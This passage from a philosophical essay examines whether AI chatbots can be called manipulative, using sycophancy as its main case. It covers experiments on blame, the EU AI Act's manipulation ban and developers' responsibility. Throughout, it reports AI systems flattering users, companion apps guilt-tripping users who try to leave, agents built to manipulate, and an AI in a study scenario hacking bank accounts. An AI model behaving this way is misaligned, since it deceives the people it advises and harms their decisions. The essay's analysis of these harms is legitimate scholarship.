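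Participants judged the action equally wrong whichever type of agent took it. Whether Jarvis knew mattered far more, accounting for about 19% of the variation in their ratings once the other factors were set aside, compared with 0.1% for the type of agent. When Jarvis knew, people gave all three agents substantial blame, although they tended to deny that the agent wanted to pollute the water. Everyday blame therefore doesn't seem to require a wish to do harm. This fits Baron's view that recklessness can be enough for manipulation, though the case involved pollution from a fertiliser rather than influence on anyone's mind.

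The robot received somewhat less blame than the others, especially when people fell ill. Oddly, a robot that knew about the pollution received less blame when the pollution caused illness than when the rain prevented it, though this difference was barely statistically significant. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible.

Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people meant "knew" literally. Participants rated four statements: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that he "knew" in quotation marks, that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If people had been speaking loosely about the robot, we would expect them to prefer the weaker wordings, but they didn't. I find this less convincing than Stuart and Kneer do, because participants rated each statement separately and could agree with all four. If Jarvis knew about the pollution,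 he also had information about it.

Other research suggests that this equal treatment depends on the story. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found that people generally credit artificial partners with less capacity for intentional action than human ones. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants led to see more of a mind in an AI also blamed it more. Kneer's story gives the robot a human name and describes what it thinks. Freire and colleagues point out that even an ordinary verb can have some effect, since "ChatGPT says" presents the program as a speaker who means something.

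*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a story in which a user tells an AI to make money and it hacks bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user and considered it more of a cause. About a quarter of their explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, and 18% mentioned a broken norm. The user hadn't asked for hacking, just as a company that trains for approval may not have asked for flattery. But the experiment compared an AI with the person instructing it, so it can't show whether people would have judged a human hacker differently.

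### Who seems manipulative in conversation

People may judge a lying robot by the same standard as a lying human but be slower to suspect a machine of having a motive. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of AI systems that enforce existing moral rules, such as a ban on forced labour in a supply chain. People rated these systems more favourably than humans in the same role, apparently because they suspected the humans of ulterior motives. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports a similar result for political arguments. People considered an AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person, and they were more open to opposing views that came from an AI.

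An experiment on charitable giving comes closest to testing whether people find a human or an AI more manipulative. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 first, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The study had 572 participants, including those who gave the advice.

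Afterwards, people rated the statement "This advisor tried to manipulate me" on a five-point scale. The average was 1.41 for ChatGPT and 1.58 for the human advisers, not a significant difference. Almost nobody felt manipulated by either, and average donations didn't differ significantly between the three groups.

ChatGPT affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. People rated an adviser as less manipulative the more it agreed with them and reassured them (a correlation of about −0.4 for both human advisers and ChatGPT). This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trust sycophantic models more. However, the agreement may often have been deserved, since there is no correct amount to give to charity. The correlation might also have arisen because advice people disliked made them suspicious, rather than because agreement reassured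 them.

The experiment doesn't show how people judge the same words from different sources, because ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers about 65. Only 64% of those who talked to a human believed they had, although the main results were the same among those who did.

People also often fail to notice that they are being manipulated. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested 233 people, some of whom talked to AI agents built to manipulate them. In one comparison, 13% of participants noticed signs of influence from a manipulative agent, such as a sense that it had an ulterior motive, and 29% noticed them from an agent that also had a set of manipulative strategies. The most common strategy recorded was "pleasure induction", which made up 30% of the total in financial conversations and 46% in emotional ones.

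Emotional pressure is easier to recognise. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* examined apps that people use for company and found manipulative tactics in over a third of the chatbots' replies to users who were saying goodbye. For example, the chatbots suggested that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss. In experiments, these tactics kept people talking out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. They also made people more likely to consider the app manipulative and to want to stop using it.

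Users may therefore object to an assistant that pleads with them to stay but welcome one that flatters them, even though most philosophical accounts count both as manipulation. The café owner hasn't noticed the rent error and so can't judge the reply well. A better experiment would show other people the whole case, including the rent error and how ratings shaped the reply. Half would read that a consultant wrote the reply and half that a chatbot did, and all would say whether it was manipulative.

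### What everyday judgements can settle

Experiments like these are good evidence of what people mean by a word. If most people call a robot's false statement a lie, a philosopher who says that machines can't lie by definition is proposing a new use of "lie". Researchers could study "manipulative" in the same way by changing one detail of a story at a time. If people called the café reply manipulative even after reading that the assistant had no aims, that would count against the claim that the everyday concept requires an intention.

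No survey can show whether the assistant has an aim. Participants in Kneer's experiment answered questions about an imaginary robot whose thoughts Kneer had made up. Stuart and Kneer hypothesize that people correctly see that a robot pursues a goal, but then mistakenly credit it with knowledge and desires. If so, people could be applying the right standard to a machine that doesn't meet it.

### The European ban

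The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems across the European Union. Article 5 lists the practices that it bans outright, and the first, Article 5(1)(a), concerns manipulation. It applies when all of the following are true:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
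3. These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
5. This causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

The European Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that they treat such conditions as cumulative, so a system is covered only if it meets all of them. A chatbot can flatter every user without breaking this rule if no significant harm is likely.

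The phrase "or the effect" suggests that nobody has to intend the distortion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also says the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. But the techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and it isn't obvious whether that refers to the company's purpose or to the technique's function within the system. On the second reading, praise that training favoured because it misled people might qualify even if the company had wanted only satisfied customers.

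Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed definitions for these terms while the law was still a draft. They would identify purposefully manipulative techniques by three features, borrowed from Carroll and colleagues: the system has an incentive to influence people, it acts with intent, and the influence is covert. They use "intent" in a technical sense that doesn't require a humanlike mind but excludes a system that misleads someone by chance.

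By these criteria, the café assistant has the incentive, and the owner doesn't know how training shaped its praise. It is still uncertain whether the assistant acts with intent. If courts adopted this definition, the law would depend on evidence that researchers don't yet have, although the phrase "or the effect" seems to make such evidence less necessary. Another problem, which Franklin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the covertness criterion excludes open manipulation such as guilt trips.

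Their definition of an informed decision is partly circular. It requires that the person understands the decision, has accurate information, isn't being manipulated and understands the AI's influence. A court would therefore have to know whether the decision was free of manipulation before it could decide whether the technique was manipulative. The requirement of accurate information is more useful in the café case, since the assistant praised finances that were wrong.

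Franklin and colleagues also wanted the ban to cover changes to people's preferences as well as their behaviour. A system can change what someone wants long before they act on it. An assistant that praised an owner's ideas for a year might make the owner find blunt advisers unbearable, without distorting any particular decision at the time.

### Whether ordinary flattery is illegal

Most sycophancy would probably fall outside Article 5(1)(a). Telling someone that their mediocre poem is wonderful may mislead them, but it is unlikely to do significant harm. The café plan is more serious, because the owner expects a profit and will make a loss. The ban would still not apply if the owner would have signed the lease without the assistant's praise. If the praise changed the owner's decision, the ban would then depend on whether the technique was "purposefully" manipulative and whether the loss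 was large enough.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update that April. The model reportedly endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication, and such a reply could plainly lead to significant harm. But anyone bringing a case would have to show that the harm came from a decision the technique caused, not just that the reply was alarming.

Flattery can also cause harm too gradually to fit the conditions easily. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm from long conversations with chatbots. A chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood for months through exchanges that each seem insignificant. Krook also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI will protect them, because they can become attached to it anyway, and some evidence suggests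 that such labels increase trust.

The training itself isn't illegal. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the guidelines confirm the Act doesn't apply to development before a system reaches the market. A company may therefore train a model on people's approval, even if the model learns to flatter users, but it can't release a model that meets the conditions of the ban.

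The guidelines won't settle the difficult cases. Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that they aren't binding. The law firm Freshfields says that they call for each case to be assessed separately, and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. However, the guidelines show how the Commission, through its AI Office, intends to coordinate enforcement. The bans were binding before member states had named the national authorities that would enforce them.

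### Intentions and effects

In Kneer's experiment, most people said that Ken had lied even when his statement was accidentally true, although fewer than 20% thought he had deceived the guest. For lying, then, the attempt matters more to people than whether it succeeds. The European ban, by contrast, depends more on harm than on intent. It doesn't cover a system built to distort people's decisions if no significant harm is likely, but it may cover a system whose harmful effects nobody intended.

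The two standards also apply to different parties. Kneer's participants judged the robot, but the ban restricts the companies and people who sell or use AI systems. A company could therefore break European law by releasing an assistant that its users would not call manipulative, because they like it and it agrees with them.

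## How much of the moral criticism applies to a trained system

Calling a person manipulative describes how she influences people and usually condemns her for it. The description can fit a chatbot that doesn't deserve the condemnation. A café owner who signs a lease because a chatbot praised the plan has a real complaint, but it could be about a manipulator, a faulty product or a careless company.

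### Four ways to use the word

One option is to keep the present concept of manipulation and see whether machines fit it. Pepp and her co-authors try this with the explanation condition, which requires no intention. If they are right, we can say that a chatbot manipulates people without changing what the word means. But many philosophers think the present concept does require an intention. Marcia Baron, for example, finds it a stretch to say that the institution of advertising manipulates people, and would rather say that advertisers do. Pepp and her co-authors also doubt that people share a single concept. They suspect there are several closely related ones, so whether the café assistant counts as manipulative may depend on which one is used.

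Another option is to call the system manipulative as a figure of speech, without claiming that it has human aims. Imagining such aims may help people predict what the system will do, and calling it manipulative may prompt them to criticise its developers or consider regulating it. But the figure of speech may mislead. Someone who pictures the assistant as a human flatterer will expect it to flatter consistently, and Huang and Zhang's results suggest that it may not. A figure of speech is also a weak basis for an accusation, because the company can fairly ask what the literal complaint is.

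Pepp and her co-authors prefer to reform the concept. They follow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's "ameliorative" approach, which is to identify a concept's legitimate purposes and then look for the concept that best serves them. One purpose of "manipulation" is to help people prevent bad influence. There is little point in guarding against the streak of mud that Jane mistook for a crack, since it probably fooled nobody else, but a feature that exists because it misleads people will go on misleading them. A concept that doesn't require intent would also suit regulators, who could examine an influence and what sustains it instead of making fallible judgements about states of mind.

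This is a good case for reform if the aim is prevention. But people also use "manipulative" to hold someone to account, and a concept designed for prevention may not serve that purpose. Calling an AI manipulative might then be like calling a drug addictive, which warns people without blaming the drug. Listeners might still hear it as an accusation, though.

In another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's volume, Sven Nyholm proposes speaking of "manipulation-like" influence. He accepts that a self-driving car is an agent of a kind, since it pursues a destination, but argues that it can't act on moral reasons or answer for what it does. On his view, manipulativeness is a moral vice, so a machine can't have it. A machine can still do some of what manipulators do, just as a robot can smile without feeling anything. It can also be part of a human–machine team that manipulates people, in which humans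 design the machine, monitor it and decide whether to keep using it.

Nyholm's wording is cautious and draws attention to the people involved. But it doesn't specify how alike the two kinds of influence are, and the resemblance may be only superficial. The idea of a team is clearest when its human members want to manipulate somebody. If the company behind the café assistant wanted only satisfied customers, it is unclear whether the team is manipulative.

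A speaker could use any of these options to say that the assistant misled the owner. The options differ in how much condemnation the word implies, and whether that condemnation is fair depends on what makes manipulation wrong.

### Wrongs that need only a victim

Harm is the simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong, though only part of it. The café owner's loss is the same whether a consultant, a chatbot or a textbook misprint caused it. But if manipulation were wrong only because of harm, manipulating people for their own good would never be wrong at all, which few philosophers believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests more modestly that harm makes manipulation worse when it occurs.

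Many philosophers think instead that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. Sarah Buss disputed this in 2005, arguing that manipulators don't take away their targets' choices and usually rely on the targets to choose. She also argued that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulative influence, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is courtship, which often involves a lot of manipulation.

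The café owner still chooses whether to sign the lease, but autonomy plausibly includes being able to achieve the goals one has chosen, and false beliefs damage that ability. The owner wanted a profitable café, and the assistant's praise made it harder to get one. In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler also reject Buss's claim that autonomy can't explain why deception is wrong. A deceiver doesn't need a mind to damage the owner's autonomy. But the misprint would damage it too, so the loss of autonomy explains what is bad for the owner without showing that anybody wronged them.

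Robert Noggle's explanation has a similar limit. He thinks manipulation is bad because it leads people into mistakes, and mistakes are bad. One objection is that victims often feel violated, not just mistaken. This objection is serious when the manipulator is a person but weaker when it is a model without aims, because an owner who learned that the assistant had no aims might reasonably stop feeling violated and regard it as a faulty instrument.

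*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds an argument from welfare. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so they tend to be worse off when outsiders' choices replace theirs. This explains what is wrong when Irving steers Tonya towards his own plan. The argument hardly fits the café case, because the assistant has no plan for the owner, and the owner needed more help from the assistant, which had received a document with the correct rent.

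### Wrongs that need a wrongdoer

Other explanations concern how the manipulator regards the target. Claudia Mills says a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason is as good as a sound one if it works. Thomas Hill finds a related idea in Kant, who thought that respecting people involves reasoning with them.

Massimo Renzo develops the Kantian idea further, arguing that manipulators exploit their targets' ability to act for reasons and make it serve the manipulators' own ends. His account also covers manipulation meant to help the target. In his example, Irving tricks Tonya into staying away from her abusive partner. Irving wants her to achieve what she had resolved to do, but he still imposes that end on her instead of leaving her free to decide.

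A model without ends can't use anyone in this way. The company has ends, including good ratings and returning customers, and the owner's false belief may help achieve them. But a company isn't clearly using people's false beliefs for anything if it doesn't know its assistant flatters them, and it comes much closer to what Renzo describes if it knows and keeps the flattery because it attracts customers.

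Criticism of a manipulator's character also seems to require somebody who has a character, though not always an individual. Greenspan argues that manipulation sets up unfair terms of social exchange, and that ethics should assess groups as well as individuals. This fits the café case unusually well, because the company offers the assistant as a source of advice but trains it partly on whether people like the advice. An owner who doesn't know this has accepted a worse bargain than it appears. Greenspan's account requires somebody who sets the terms, but the terms could be unfair even if nobody meant to be unfair or manipulative, just as a landlord who copies an unfair clause from a template has still offered an unfair lease.

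### Harmless manipulation and violated rights

Shlomo Cohen goes further than Buss. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that manipulation isn't even slightly wrong in itself, because some cases lack deception, some lack exploitation and some lack disrespect. He also denies that it is bad in itself, because he thinks people need it as a "social lubricant" that helps them cooperate and understand one another when plain reasoning would fail.

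Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, uses an ordinary morning to illustrate how common manipulation is. You set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry yourself out of bed, tell your small daughter that dressing faster than you will prove she is grown up, and give your grouchy landlord a big smile on the stairs. An assistant that compliments the name of a user's café before mentioning its rent would be doing something similar.

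If Cohen is right, calling the assistant manipulative isn't yet a criticism, and the critic has to say what was wrong with this particular influence. The fault is easy to identify in the café case, because the owner asked for an assessment and the assistant gave a misleading one. Cohen's argument is less reassuring about chatbots in general, because his examples mostly involve people who have to get along with one another, such as someone placating a landlord, and an assistant isn't in that position. It may sometimes need tact to help a nervous user listen, but that doesn't justify leaving out what the user needs to hear.

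In her own summary in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation always infringes some other right against interference. She rejects the common view that manipulation is wrong because it impairs or bypasses a person's reasoning. Some of her examples are manipulations that make people reason worse but, in her view, don't wrong them. In one, a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, to make him take foolish risks. In another, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap.

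Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that the morality of such tactics is disputed. Even if they are permissible, this may be because players and traders follow conventions that allow them, and manipulation could still be wrong where no such convention applies. Gibert also describes a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, and points out that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology afterwards. Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, although locking people up is normally wrong.

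Parmer's best objection uses an example that Gibert discusses. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Hoping he will give up on Sue, Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only dated tall men. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert denies that there is a separate right against manipulation but has no general theory of which rights people have.

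The missing theory matters less in the café case. Someone who asks an adviser to review a plan surely has a claim not to be misled about it, whatever the full list of rights turns out to be. On Gibert's view, the owner can therefore complain without first proving that a chatbot can manipulate anyone. The view is less helpful if the assistant pleads with the owner to keep talking, because that might mislead nobody and it isn't obvious which right it would infringe.

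Violating a right also requires having a duty to respect it. A falling branch can injure someone without violating their rights, because it has no duties. If a model has no duties either, the owner's claim must be against the people who built the assistant and offered it as an adviser.

### Whether developers are to blame

Developers can be at fault for manipulation they did not want if they took too little care to prevent it. Their natural defence is that they neither intended nor foresaw the system's flattery.

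*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses this defence in the case of AI agents built to attack computer systems. Luciano Floridi has proposed that everyone who causally contributes to a harmful outcome should bear full responsibility by default, whatever they intended. The paper objects that some developers take proper care and still can't reasonably foresee the outcome. Blaming them afterwards holds them accountable for a time when they lacked the knowledge that blame requires. Their role may still give them duties, such as repairing the system.

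Lack of intention is a weaker excuse than lack of foresight. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that developers can be liable for a reply nobody intended if their deliberate decisions made replies of that kind a foreseeable risk. The randomness in a model's output doesn't excuse developers, but it does mean that we should judge them on how they shaped the range of likely replies and on what they knew or should have known about the risks. In the café example, no engineer decided to praise this owner's plan, but the company chose which ratings to use and how strongly to train on them, and those choices made such praise likely. The paper compares this liability to people's responsibility for harm done by their children or pets.

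Another defence is that too many people are involved for anyone to be responsible. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) lists sycophancy among the technical features that create a "responsibility gap", in which a learning system does harm but no single person is fully responsible. Nobody can say exactly why a model produced a particular word, and engineers, product designers, platform owners, regulators and users can all blame one another. This is a real difficulty, but it is smaller for sycophancy than for a freak error, because sycophancy is a tendency, and the paper accepts that people can describe a model's tendencies. A company can test for sycophancy by giving its assistant a few hundred unsound plans and checking how often it praises them.

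Users don't agree on whom to blame either. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reports that many held companies and developers accountable for manipulative chatbot behaviour, while others blamed the model or even the user. It warns that a chatbot's personality can serve as a scapegoat and argues that human organisations should be accountable. It also sensibly asks users to be cautious, but a café owner who didn't check the rent is at fault for that mistake, not for the assistant's praise.

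### Once developers know

Developers can no longer plausibly say in their defence that sycophancy in general came as a surprise. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra wrote about "sycophants" as a possible future problem. By 2023, Perez, Sharma and their colleagues had measured sycophancy in real models. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. That August, Georgetown Law published a list of reported harms, including medical and financial ones, and in 2026 *Science* published the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

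A company might still miss a particular form of manipulation, such as the selective encouragement that standard tests often failed to detect in Williams and colleagues' model. It would have a reasonable excuse if it had looked carefully for such behaviour, but not if it hadn't looked.

The philosopher Goodrich defends a moderate view, on which people who do wrong without knowing it can be partly to blame if their ignorance came from an earlier culpable act. Critics ask how an earlier fault could make someone culpable for a later act that they didn't know was wrong. On the moderate view, OpenAI's failure to test the GPT-4o update for sycophancy could make it partly to blame for the flattery that followed. A critic could still blame OpenAI for not testing the update.

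Once a company knows its chatbot is sycophantic, keeping the behaviour becomes a choice, because the company can measure it and decide how hard to work on reducing it. The security expert Schneier goes further in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, saying that nothing about the technology makes chatbots sycophantic and that companies decide to make them so. This is too strong as an explanation of where sycophancy comes from, because models copy some of it from human text, but it better describes what companies are responsible for now.

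AI companies also have a reason not to try very hard to reduce sycophancy. Schneier quotes Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that there has been "little incentive for sycophancy to diminish", because users prefer it and it increases engagement. Webb Keane, an anthropologist, told TIME that sycophancy is a new version of a "dark pattern", a deliberate trick such as hiding the unsubscribe link. That description would fit a company that measured the flattery and kept it because it brought customers back. Such a company couldn't call the flattery a side effect. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means to one's chosen end.

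Other companies may deserve much less blame, even if their models still flatter people. Anthropic, for example, has trained its models against sycophancy in relationship advice. Nobody knows how to remove sycophancy completely, so the fairest test is probably whether a company works as hard on it as on other faults that could harm users' finances or health as much.

### Vice without blame

Even if the blame belongs to the company, people can still criticise the model. Keshet denies that models bear moral responsibility but accepts that people can judge their outputs by moral and other norms. It is harder to say whether a model can have a vice. Nyholm's argument implies that it can't have the vice of manipulativeness, because people can hold anyone with such a vice responsible for it.

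People sometimes have vices they aren't to blame for. A man whose parents hit him whenever he disagreed with them may grow up unable to give anyone bad news. This is a fault in his character, and his friends have reason to discount his praise, but it would be harsh to blame him for it. But he has a mind, so his case doesn't show that something without one could have a vice.

Groups may be a closer comparison. Baddorf and McKay's *A Theory of Collective Virtue* begins with people's talk of "Enron's greed", although it can sound absurd to say that a company has mental capacities. Baddorf and McKay think there are counterexamples to one way of avoiding the absurdity, which is to say that a group's vice is just the sum of its members' vices.

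It would also fail for the café assistant. Strong training can turn a majority's preference for praise into almost constant praise, even if none of the raters is obsequious. Each may just have preferred the kinder of two replies. So if the assistant has a vice, it isn't the sum of the raters' vices, though it may be the kind of collective vice that *Human-in-the-feedback-loop* asks about.

A vice should also be a fairly stable trait, and models may not be stable enough to have one. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant context can significantly shift a model's moral judgements. The paper compares this to situationism, a line of research suggesting that small features of a situation strongly affect how people judge and behave. It recommends keeping models away from settings that bring out poor judgement and placing responsibility on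 designers, developers and users.

This is a good reason not to call a model obsequious after a few flattering replies. But situationists raise the same doubt about human character, and a narrow trait can be stable even if a broad one isn't. An assistant might be unpredictable about politics and still praise nearly every business plan whose owner sounds hopeful. People choosing an adviser would want to know that, and it would be fair to describe the assistant to them as "obsequious about business plans".

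Even if we call this a vice, it would not make sense to punish the assistant or demand that it feel ashamed. The remedy is to retrain it or stop using it for business advice. The owner might still want an apology, but the assistant's apology would mean little, because a gracious apology is another reply that people tend to rate highly.
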